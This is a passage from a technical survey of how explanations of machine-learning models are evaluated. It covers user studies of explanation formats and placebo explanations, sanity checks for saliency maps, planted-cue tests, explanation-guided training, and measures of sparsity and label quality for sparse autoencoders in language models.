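| Explanation that most people preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI made an error: photographs | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI made an error: ingredients | 41% | 48% |

When people made their own decisions, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they caught the AI's errors more often with the photographs. The AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, for example, and people could see the mistake by comparing the meal with four pictures of fries. When the AI was right, people were about as accurate with photographs (78%) as with ingredients (81%).

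The prediction experiment did not reveal this difference, since people predicted the AI equally well with either explanation. They preferred the photographs, which turned out better for catching errors, but their prediction scores did not support that preference. This is a problem for anyone who validates sparsity or reasonableness with a simulatability test, because the test may not predict how people will perform in real use.

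Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but they can judge a meal without reading them. In the prediction experiment, people found the ingredient lists more demanding. The researchers suspect that people in the decision experiment avoided that effort by accepting the AI's recommendation. In a further study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the photographs. Talking through their reasoning may have made them examine the explanations more closely.

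Explanations did help overall. People answered 46% of the questions correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. Repeat runs of both experiments gave the same main results. But the two formats differ in so many ways that the study cannot show which property of the photographs helped people notice errors. Liao and colleagues suggest testing directly whether people can tell from an explanation when a prediction is uncertain.

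### Explanations with nothing in them

Ratings would be a particularly poor guide if people approved of explanations with no content. In a social psychology experiment, Langer and co-authors asked people at a library copier to let someone go ahead of them. For a small request, 60% agreed when they heard no reason, and 94% agreed when they heard that the person was in a rush. When they heard that the person had to make copies, which doesn't explain why the person should go first, 93% agreed.

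Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw real explanations of how the app used calories and nutritional values, along with its level of certainty.

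| Median answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| I feel I have understood how the algorithm processed the data | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The app's explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Those who chose it after a placebo explanation said they wanted the best result for the mother and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes.

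These results are only suggestive, because each group had just ten people and the researchers ran no significance tests. The placebo also had some content, since it promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, which could have persuaded people to choose the salad even if the word "because" had no effect. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing new explanations with both a placebo and no explanation, to separate the effect of their content from the effect of having any explanation at all.

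Two larger studies have since compared placebo explanations with no explanation, adding a third group that received actionable explanations, which give people something they can use in the task. Shymanski and colleagues found that actionable explanations significantly improved performance, but their survey showed no significant differences between the three groups. A researcher with only the survey would have concluded that all three conditions were equally good. The survey also doesn't support their more general claim that most explanations raise satisfaction. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, people with actionable explanations made the smallest errors and improved most between practice and testing. People with placebos did slightly worse than those with no explanation, but satisfaction with the practice did not differ significantly between the groups.

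Explanations with false content can do more harm than empty ones. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) found that a misleading explanation can lead experts to trust a model they would otherwise reject. But people do not accept every plausible explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won, and participants tended to follow their own intuition. Most people have opinions about pop songs, however, and may be easier to sway on subjects they have no opinion about.

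### When acceptance matters

Even a correct explanation is useless if people ignore it. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues had people use an image classifier and estimate its accuracy. People significantly underestimated the accuracy when the explanations made little sense to them, even though they could observe how well the classifier performed. A hospital could buy an accurate model whose explanations its doctors reject, as Kononenko's doctors did. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI, and recommend measuring them alongside performance.

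A designer can sometimes make a model more acceptable without making it much less accurate. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe rules about unemployment that separate mainland France from its overseas departments. Such rules work well with latitude and longitude, with population and area, or with an odd mixture such as a geographic feature and a demographic one. In earlier work, they found that many people trust a rule more when its conditions belong together. In 2014, Gabriel and co-authors changed a rule-learning program to favour such combinations, without much loss of accuracy.

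This works because the rule is the model, so the tidier rule describes how the model decides just as accurately. The same reasoning does not apply to explanations of an existing neural network. If the network relies on latitude and population, an explanation that cites latitude and longitude will look more coherent but be wrong.

Distrust of a strange explanation is also sometimes justified. People in Nourani and colleagues' experiment had evidence that the classifier was more accurate than they thought, but in the separate case of the wolf classifier, those who lost trust because of the snow were right. An accurate model whose explanation looks absurd is worth testing on cases where the absurd reason would give the wrong answer, such as a husky in the snow.

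## Tests that change the model and watch the explanation

Nobody can tell from a heat map alone whether it describes the model, but researchers can learn more by changing the model and computing the map again. If the map stays the same after they replace all the network's learned weights with random numbers, it did not depend on what the network learned. Researchers can also plant a cue in the training data and check that the model relies on it, so they know in advance what a correct explanation should highlight.

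### Replacing what the network learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the first approach to saliency maps, the heat maps that attribution methods draw over an image's pixels. Been Kim, who had complained in the 2017 tutorial that researchers judged explanations by looking at them, was a co-author. The paper illustrates the idea with a function of two inputs:

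f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient gives the slope for each input, meaning how much the output rises when that input rises by one. Here the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights from 3 and 1 to −1 and 2 changes it from (3, 1) to (−1, 2). A method that still returned (3, 1) after the change would be describing the old function.

An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image using only the image itself, so its output doesn't depend on a model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues placed its output for three photographs beside saliency maps for a trained network, and it looked strikingly similar to several of the maps. The outline of a bird seems a sensible reason for calling something a bird, so a viewer can easily mistake the edge detector's output for an explanation of the network's decision.

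Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, in 17 steps from the output down to the input, and compared the maps with the originals after each step. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

| Method | How it scores pixels | Effect of random weights on the map |
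|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score for each pixel | Clear change |
| GradCAM | Weighted activity in the last layer of image filters, drawn as a coarse map | Clear change |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Slope multiplied by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost none |
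| Guided GradCAM | The GradCAM map multiplied by the guided backpropagation map | Almost none |

The third row shows why looking at maps can mislead. With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

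The object stays visible because these methods multiply by the input, so black pixels, for example, can score zero whatever the model's weights are. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map. They found that conclusions from images did not transfer directly to text.

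In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. Gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image) and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, and an analyst could easily have accepted the integrated gradients maps too. If a map of a CT scan looked the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

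*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews the results and notes that only gradient and GradCAM passed both tests outright. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts SmoothGrad as passing the weight test too, but notes that its map turns into a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise.

Part of the reason lies in the networks' design. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU), and adds up the rest. Let a be 1 where the filter's result is not negative and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

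Σ a(i + k, j + l) × w(k, l), with k and l running from −1 to 1

In a uniform part of the image, every pixel has the same nine values of a around it, each a one or a zero, so all the pixels get the same score. Near an edge, the pattern of values varies from pixel to pixel, so the scores vary too. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is untrained.

### When a correct map should stay the same

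A map that barely changes when the network's weights are randomised may still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A trained network should use the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it too because nothing else is there, so both maps could be correct to show the digit. The test with shuffled labels has the same problem, because a network that memorises those labels also has to get its information from the digit.

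Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The choice of task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to test the maps. They therefore average over the tasks t that an image x could belong to:

effect of training = Σ Pr(t | x) × [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)]

Here M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and S is the saliency map. The 2018 tests used only ordinary tasks, for which the saliency maps of M_t and M′ may agree.

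Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks with a different correct answer to distinguish the maps of trained and untrained networks. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Guided backpropagation now produced clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the maps for an untrained network and for one not trained on this task highlighted both.

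These experiments refute the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. But someone debugging an ordinary photograph classifier may still get almost the same map from a trained network and a random one, and so be unable to use the map to tell them apart.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, found that results also depend on the network. They tested four methods on three systems that locate objects in images, scoring changes by eye on a sample of 15. Guided backpropagation did as well as the other methods on EfficientDet-D0, which has no ReLUs for it to modify, so it behaved like the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, it had the lowest score. A method that fails on one network therefore may not fail on another.

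### How noise passes the test

The choice of similarity measure can also decide which methods pass. A common one is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares small patches of two images. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examine its formula for two maps A and B:

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

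The μ terms are the average scores in a patch, the σ² terms are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor becomes C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is usually small. A method that returned random noise would therefore score almost perfectly on a test that rewards low similarity. Gradients in deep networks with ReLUs resemble noise, so gradient methods have an advantage over methods with smoother maps.

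Adebayo and colleagues counted GradCAM, for example, among the methods that passed. But its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the original maps, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed.

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising a network from the output down, because this leaves information in the lower layers. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should give the pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of one network, the surface of a lake and an area of grass correctly stayed irrelevant.

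Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose a neuron receives equal numbers of strong and weak signals, and every strong signal is at least ten times as large as any weak one. Binder and colleagues proved that, with random weights, the weak signals have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more in total than the strong ones. Some networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When they randomised one late layer of such a network, its outputs remained similar, so a faithful explanation had to remain similar too.

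These arguments apply mainly to the early steps of the 2018 test. By the last step every layer was random, yet guided backpropagation's maps had barely changed. Yona and Greenfeld's objection is more relevant to that step, since even random filters respond to an object's outline.

Binder and colleagues started investigating because another test gave the opposite ranking. They replaced the regions that a method scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell, averaging over 1,000 photographs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Binder and several co-authors had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the result. The blurring test also has a weakness, because a method that simply marks objects' outlines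 could do well if classifiers generally rely on outlines.

They conclude that randomisation should be used only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the explanation. One method is not better than another just because its explanation changes more.

### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One was to average each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, so that noise counts for less. This made gradient methods look worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But it narrowed the gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

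The other version drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

score = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e)

Here e is the original explanation, ê is the explanation after randomisation, and ξ is an entropy. A random network has less to explain, so the explanation should become less orderly and the test's score should be positive. To calculate ξ, Hedström and colleagues sort the pixel scores into bins and measure how evenly the scores fill the bins. Bhatt and colleagues measure sparsity with a different entropy, which is highest when every pixel has the same score, whereas ξ is zero for such a map.

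The second version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result. No method did best on every network and dataset. In some settings, GradCAM, SmoothGrad and a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked slightly below randomly generated scores.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests by checking whether results stayed stable after small disturbances and changed after large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the revised ones between 0.53 and 0.74. The revised tests usually improve on the original, but none is reliable enough to be the only basis for choosing an explanation method.

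Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested gave explanations that changed to some degree when the network did, so all of them pass the yes-or-no version of the test. That version can still rule out an edge detector, or a program that names age as the reason for every COMPAS rating, but it doesn't help researchers choose between common attribution methods. Comparison with a random network is still a useful baseline, including for features that researchers find inside language models.

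A method can pass and still be wrong, as the two-input function shows. Suppose a method returns (w₂, w₁) instead of (w₁, w₂). Its explanation changes whenever the weights do, so it passes, but it gives each input the other's weight. To catch this mistake, a researcher has to know which input the model relies on.

### Planting a cue

In a planted-cue test, the researcher adds a shortcut to the training data and confirms that the model has learned it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In the training data for a network that estimates bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty. Their other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

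The researchers tested whether a network relied on the cue by adding it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as a shortcut model if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the cue. A normal model had to score below 10% for every cue and class. A correct map of a shortcut model's decision about an image with the tag should highlight only the tag.

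The table gives the average SSIM for the hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
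| Shortcut model and normal model, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 tests, was the best at highlighting a tag that the model used. But all four methods also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, as the second row shows. For the dog photographs, the gradient's map resembled the tag more closely for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). A tag has sharp edges, which saliency methods may highlight whether or not the model uses the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on the blurred background.

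The third row concerns a user who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without one. With guided backpropagation, the defective model's maps look much like the normal model's. The other methods' maps are less similar, but this doesn't help the user much, because two separately trained networks may have different noisy maps anyway, and the user usually has no normal model for comparison.

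### Shortcuts that users don't suspect

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced a decision, TCAV results, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes.

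| Median recommendation for the shortcut model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people less willing to recommend the defective model, but without a warning the median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. The only people who rejected the model had both the warning and TCAV, a method that requires someone to name the suspected cue in advance.

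In the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, explanations led most participants to notice the snow. That shortcut was easy to see, and the explanation highlighted an image that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to confirm a suspicion. This involves choosing an image that contains the suspected cue and explaining the score for the class that the cue would favour.

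Maps can contain evidence that people don't notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 200 networks to recognise simple shapes, 100 with a shortcut and 100 without. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a second classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a shortcut model. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would be right half the time.

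The classifier labeled 72% to 83% of integrated-gradients maps correctly on one set of shapes, depending on the shortcut. It labeled at least 98% correctly on another set, and did almost as well on images that lacked the cue and did not belong to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such maps that a person could use.

The paper describes the shortcut as unknown, but its classifier had learned from maps of 70 models with that same shortcut. Someone inspecting a single hospital model has no such collection. The experiment shows that the maps contain information about the shortcut, but not how to extract it without knowing what to look for.

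Cardozo and colleagues also criticised using SSIM in these tests. On an artificial example, an ideal explanation scored 1.00 for highlighting the cue, and a map of pure noise scored 0.97. Figures like those for the hospital tag are therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline.

### Training a model to have reasonable explanations

If people have marked the evidence that a model should use, a developer can train the model until its explanations match the marks. This is called explanation-guided learning, and it adds a second term to the usual training objective:

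total loss = classification loss + λ × guidance loss

The number λ sets how much the guidance counts. The hope is that a model with more reasonable explanations will also make decisions for better reasons. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this with planted cues.

Researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to identify the clothing. Each of the ten types of clothing had its own cue, which was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background photograph, or a tint over the whole image. The cue matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. Because the researchers had made the images, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the clothing.

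They tried four kinds of guidance. Two change the images that the network sees in training:

- **Sufficiency** trains it to classify the clothing with everything else removed.
- **Uncertainty** trains it to be unsure when the clothing is missing.

The other two act on the gradient map:

- **Invariance** penalises any weight that falls outside the clothing.
- **Alignment** rewards a map for resembling the outline of the clothing.

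Dembinsky and colleagues measured four results separately, including robustness, reliance and reasonableness. Robustness was the network's accuracy on images where the cue no longer predicted the clothing. Reliance was its accuracy on the clothing alone minus its accuracy on the cue alone. For reasonableness, they calculated an overlap score, the share of an explanation's weight that fell on the clothing. They did this with six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP.

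For fidelity, they removed pixels from each image in order of their scores. Let Mᵢ be 1 if the network keeps its original prediction after i steps of removing the highest-scoring pixels first, and 0 if it does not. Let Lᵢ be the same for removing the lowest-scoring pixels first. Then, summing over n steps,

fidelity = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × [(n − i + 1) / n]³

A faithful explanation should score high, because removing the pixels it ranks highest soon changes the prediction and removing those it ranks lowest does not. The cubed term gives more weight to the early steps.

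The table summarises the results for ResNet18, the network that the paper reports in most detail.

| Guidance | Robustness | Reasonableness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clearest gains, averaging up to 4.8 percentage points | Modest gains | Often lower |
| Invariance and alignment | Average gains of at most 1.6 points | Clearest gains, averaging up to 14 points | Higher for some gradient-based maps |
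| Uncertainty | Rarely better | No consistent gain | No clear pattern |

The guidance that most improved how the explanations looked did little to stop the networks relying on shortcuts. The gains in reasonableness were also clearest for the gradient map used in training and two closely related methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and were weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. If the network had switched to using the clothing, one would expect all six methods to show it, so training seems to have changed the gradients more than the network's decisions.

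Sufficiency worked better because it removed the shortcut from some of the training images. When the shortcut was the corner square or the strongest background cue, sufficiency made networks more accurate on the clothing alone and less dependent on the cue. It helped much less with the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains when the rest of the image is removed. The networks that improved were often less accurate on images where the cue still worked, as one would expect if they had stopped using it.

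More robust networks did not necessarily have more faithful explanations. When the background matched the clothing in 95% of training images, sufficiency improved robustness and reliance on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. Sufficiency also adapts a network to images with missing backgrounds, which could affect a test that removes pixels, but adding noise to the pixels instead of removing them led to the same general conclusions.

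Combining all four kinds of guidance gave the most surprising result. With the corner square at 95%, it made ResNet18 more robust and more reliant on the clothing, and it made the explanations more reasonable, but fidelity fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations shifted towards the clothing more than the network did. Before the guidance, a map that highlighted the square could score well for fidelity because the network was using the square.

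We therefore can't infer from fidelity that a model uses the right evidence, or from reasonableness that an explanation is faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ for its effect on robustness, so their main results don't show the largest possible gains in the other measures. When they chose it for reasonableness or fidelity instead, gains in one measure still didn't reliably bring gains in the others. Results from a second network, a vision transformer, supported the same broad conclusions, although its fidelity improved more often.

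The artificial images make these comparisons possible but also limit them. Each network had one planted shortcut, and the researchers had an exact outline of the evidence the network was supposed to use. A network trained on hospital scans may combine several weak cues, some of them medically relevant, and a method that finds a coloured square could miss that combination. Doctors may also disagree about which pixels to mark.

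## Measurements on features found inside language models

The features discussed so far have mostly been parts of the input, such as words, pixels or the number of bathrooms. Researchers also look for features inside large language models. These models read text as tokens, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 numbers. A single number is usually hard for a person to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated concepts.

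According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activation vectors. Each concept has its own direction in the space of these vectors, and only a few concepts are present at any one token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Both questions from Kim and Doshi-Velez's tutorial apply here in a new form. Researchers count how many features the autoencoder uses for each token, and they judge whether a feature makes sense by testing how well a short written label predicts when the feature is active.

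### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation vector with n numbers. An encoder turns x into m strengths, one for each feature, where m is much larger than n:

z = f(Wx + b)

Training sets W and b, and the function f turns most of the strengths into zeros. A decoder then tries to rebuild x by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m + c

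The directions d₁ to d_m make up the dictionary, and c is a constant. A feature fires on a token when its strength is above zero. In the standard design, training tries to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ makes fewer features fire.

Other designs control the number of active features more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka autoencoders learn nested dictionaries, in which the smaller sets of features also have to reconstruct the vector on their own.

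Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of features that fire on a token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 between 80 and 320. A token therefore uses less than half a percent of the dictionary on average. Even 80 features make a long explanation for a person, since eight visible coefficients seemed to make the apartment model harder to predict.

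Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, justify a low L0 on the grounds that nobody could use an explanation with a thousand features, even if each stood for exactly one concept. But L0 only counts the features that fire and ignores how strongly they do. In autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, the dominant features had a larger share of activity when L0 was lower in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary size. Zhang and Wang ask whether forcing L0 down separates concepts more finely or mainly silences the weaker features. In some autoencoders, the features with the largest share of activity were also harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest.

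### How the penalty rewards absorption

A sparsity penalty can favour a feature that is wrong. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of feature absorption, in which a feature that should fire on every word starting with S stays silent on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" covers it.

Suppose the activation vector for "short" combines two perpendicular directions, one for "starts with S" at strength 3 and one for everything else about the word at strength 4. The autoencoder can keep these as two separate features, or it can learn a single "short" feature made of 0.6 of the first direction and 0.8 of the second. At strength 5, the single feature reproduces the vector exactly, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4.

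| | Strength of "starts with S" | Strength of "short" | Sparsity penalty (before multiplying by λ) | Features firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Both solutions reconstruct the vector perfectly, but absorption has the lower penalty. It also does better under a TopK limit, because it leaves room for another feature. Jin and colleagues prove that both kinds of sparsity favour absorption in a general two-feature case.

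Absorption improves L0 but makes the general feature less accurate. The feature is inactive on "short", so anyone who takes inactivity to mean that a word does not start with S will be wrong about that word. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier study that found absorption in hundreds of autoencoders for language models. They also describe feature splitting, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" splits into narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry". Each narrower feature may be easy to label, but the general concept that the model uses is harder to find.

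The proposed remedy is to add a penalty calculated across a batch of tokens. Each feature contributes the square root of the sum of its squared strengths. Suppose the batch contains "short" and ten other words starting with S, with the general direction at strength 3 in every word. With separate features, the total penalty is √(11 × 3²) + 4, or 13.9. With absorption, it is √(10 × 3²) + 5, or 14.5, so the separate features now have the lower penalty.

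With only one other S-word in the batch, absorption would still score better, at 8.0 against 8.2. The remedy therefore depends on the general concept being much more common than the specific one. Jin and colleagues found that the exact condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs of absorption-affected features they checked. They apply the penalty only to features with similar directions, to avoid merging unrelated concepts. They report less absorption and splitting, with no loss of reconstruction quality.

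### Choosing how many features may fire

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model, but researchers can choose it correctly on artificial data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues mixed 512 known features into vectors of 256 numbers. With a large enough dictionary, autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly, but only when the sparsity penalty was within a certain range. According to the title of a 2025 paper by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which Korznikov and colleagues cite, an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features.

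The correct L0 does not guarantee correct features either. Korznikov and colleagues created a harder test with 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, where an average of 20 were active at a time. They gave each autoencoder a dictionary of 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67% of the variance in the vectors, which would normally count as fairly good reconstruction. But BatchTopK recovered only 3 directions, and the other two also found almost none. The task was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions.

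When some directions were much more common than others, as with concepts in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. They found almost only the most common directions. All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance. The directions in this test were independent of each other, and Korznikov and colleagues expect real cases to be harder because concepts in a real model are not independent.

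A tight limit on how many features can fire encourages absorption, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that loosening the limit can make features less sensitive. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, and measured sensitivity by checking whether a feature that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase. The table gives the results for rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of tokens.

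| Features allowed per token (k) | Rare features that still fired on the paraphrase | Vectors with almost no gap at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

As k grows, the weakest features included are barely stronger than the strongest ones excluded, so a small change in wording can change which are included. After paraphrasing, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cut-off dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Over the same range of k, the reconstruction error of the largest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Someone who picked k to minimize reconstruction error would therefore get the least stable rare features.

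Some of these dropouts may be correct, since a feature that responds to a particular word should stop firing when the paraphrase removes it. Huang and colleagues also found that training features to stay ahead of their closest competitors on paraphrases raised the stability of rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts.

### Larger dictionaries and human concepts

Stability in that experiment barely changed with dictionary size, staying between 57.0% and 58.9% for all three sizes. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) that larger dictionaries could align less well with human concepts. They studied the image models CLIP and DINOv2 because existing photo collections come with detailed human annotations, such as whether a bird has a striped belly.

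For each annotated attribute, they searched for up to three features that together fired on the right images, and measured the match with the F1 score. A large dictionary has more chances of a lucky match, so they subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They then used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, for example turning a plain belly into a striped one. If the matches are right, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off:

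score = Δ_add − Δ_remove

Each Δ is the average change, from −1 to 1, in whether the matched features fire. A perfect score is therefore 2.

For TopK autoencoders on bird photographs, the match with the annotations improved as the dictionary grew up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. For photographs of everyday scenes, the response to edits eventually declined in three of the four designs as the dictionary grew, even though the matches had improved or levelled off. Matryoshka autoencoders kept improving up to 2,048 features. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

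These dictionaries had at most 4,096 features, far fewer than those used for language models, so the best size may be different for language models. A large dictionary might also contain a feature for a type of stripe that annotators never named, which the test would not count. But missing annotations would not explain why features that matched the annotations better responded less well when the attribute changed.

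### How a program scores a label

A dictionary with tens of thousands of features is too large to label by hand, so researchers have language models do it. Korznikov and colleagues followed a typical procedure. For each of 200 features, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts on which the feature fired most strongly and asked for a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model received the description and 100 new texts, half of which made the feature fire, and predicted which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing scores 0.5.

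This is forward simulation, with a language model replacing the person and a single feature replacing the whole model. It is more demanding than asking whether a label sounds reasonable, because a convincing label scores badly if it doesn't predict the feature's activations. Researchers often go further and treat a high average score as evidence that the autoencoder has found concepts the model learned.

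Scoring methods differ in what the second model predicts. In detection, as above, it predicts which texts make the feature fire. In fuzzing, it is given a text with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens. In simulation, it predicts the feature's strength on every token, and these predictions are compared with the real strengths.

### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

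Heap and colleagues applied Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights test to label scores, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained separate TopK autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on several versions in which most or all of the weights were untrained. One version had the weights the model started with before training. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the network or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

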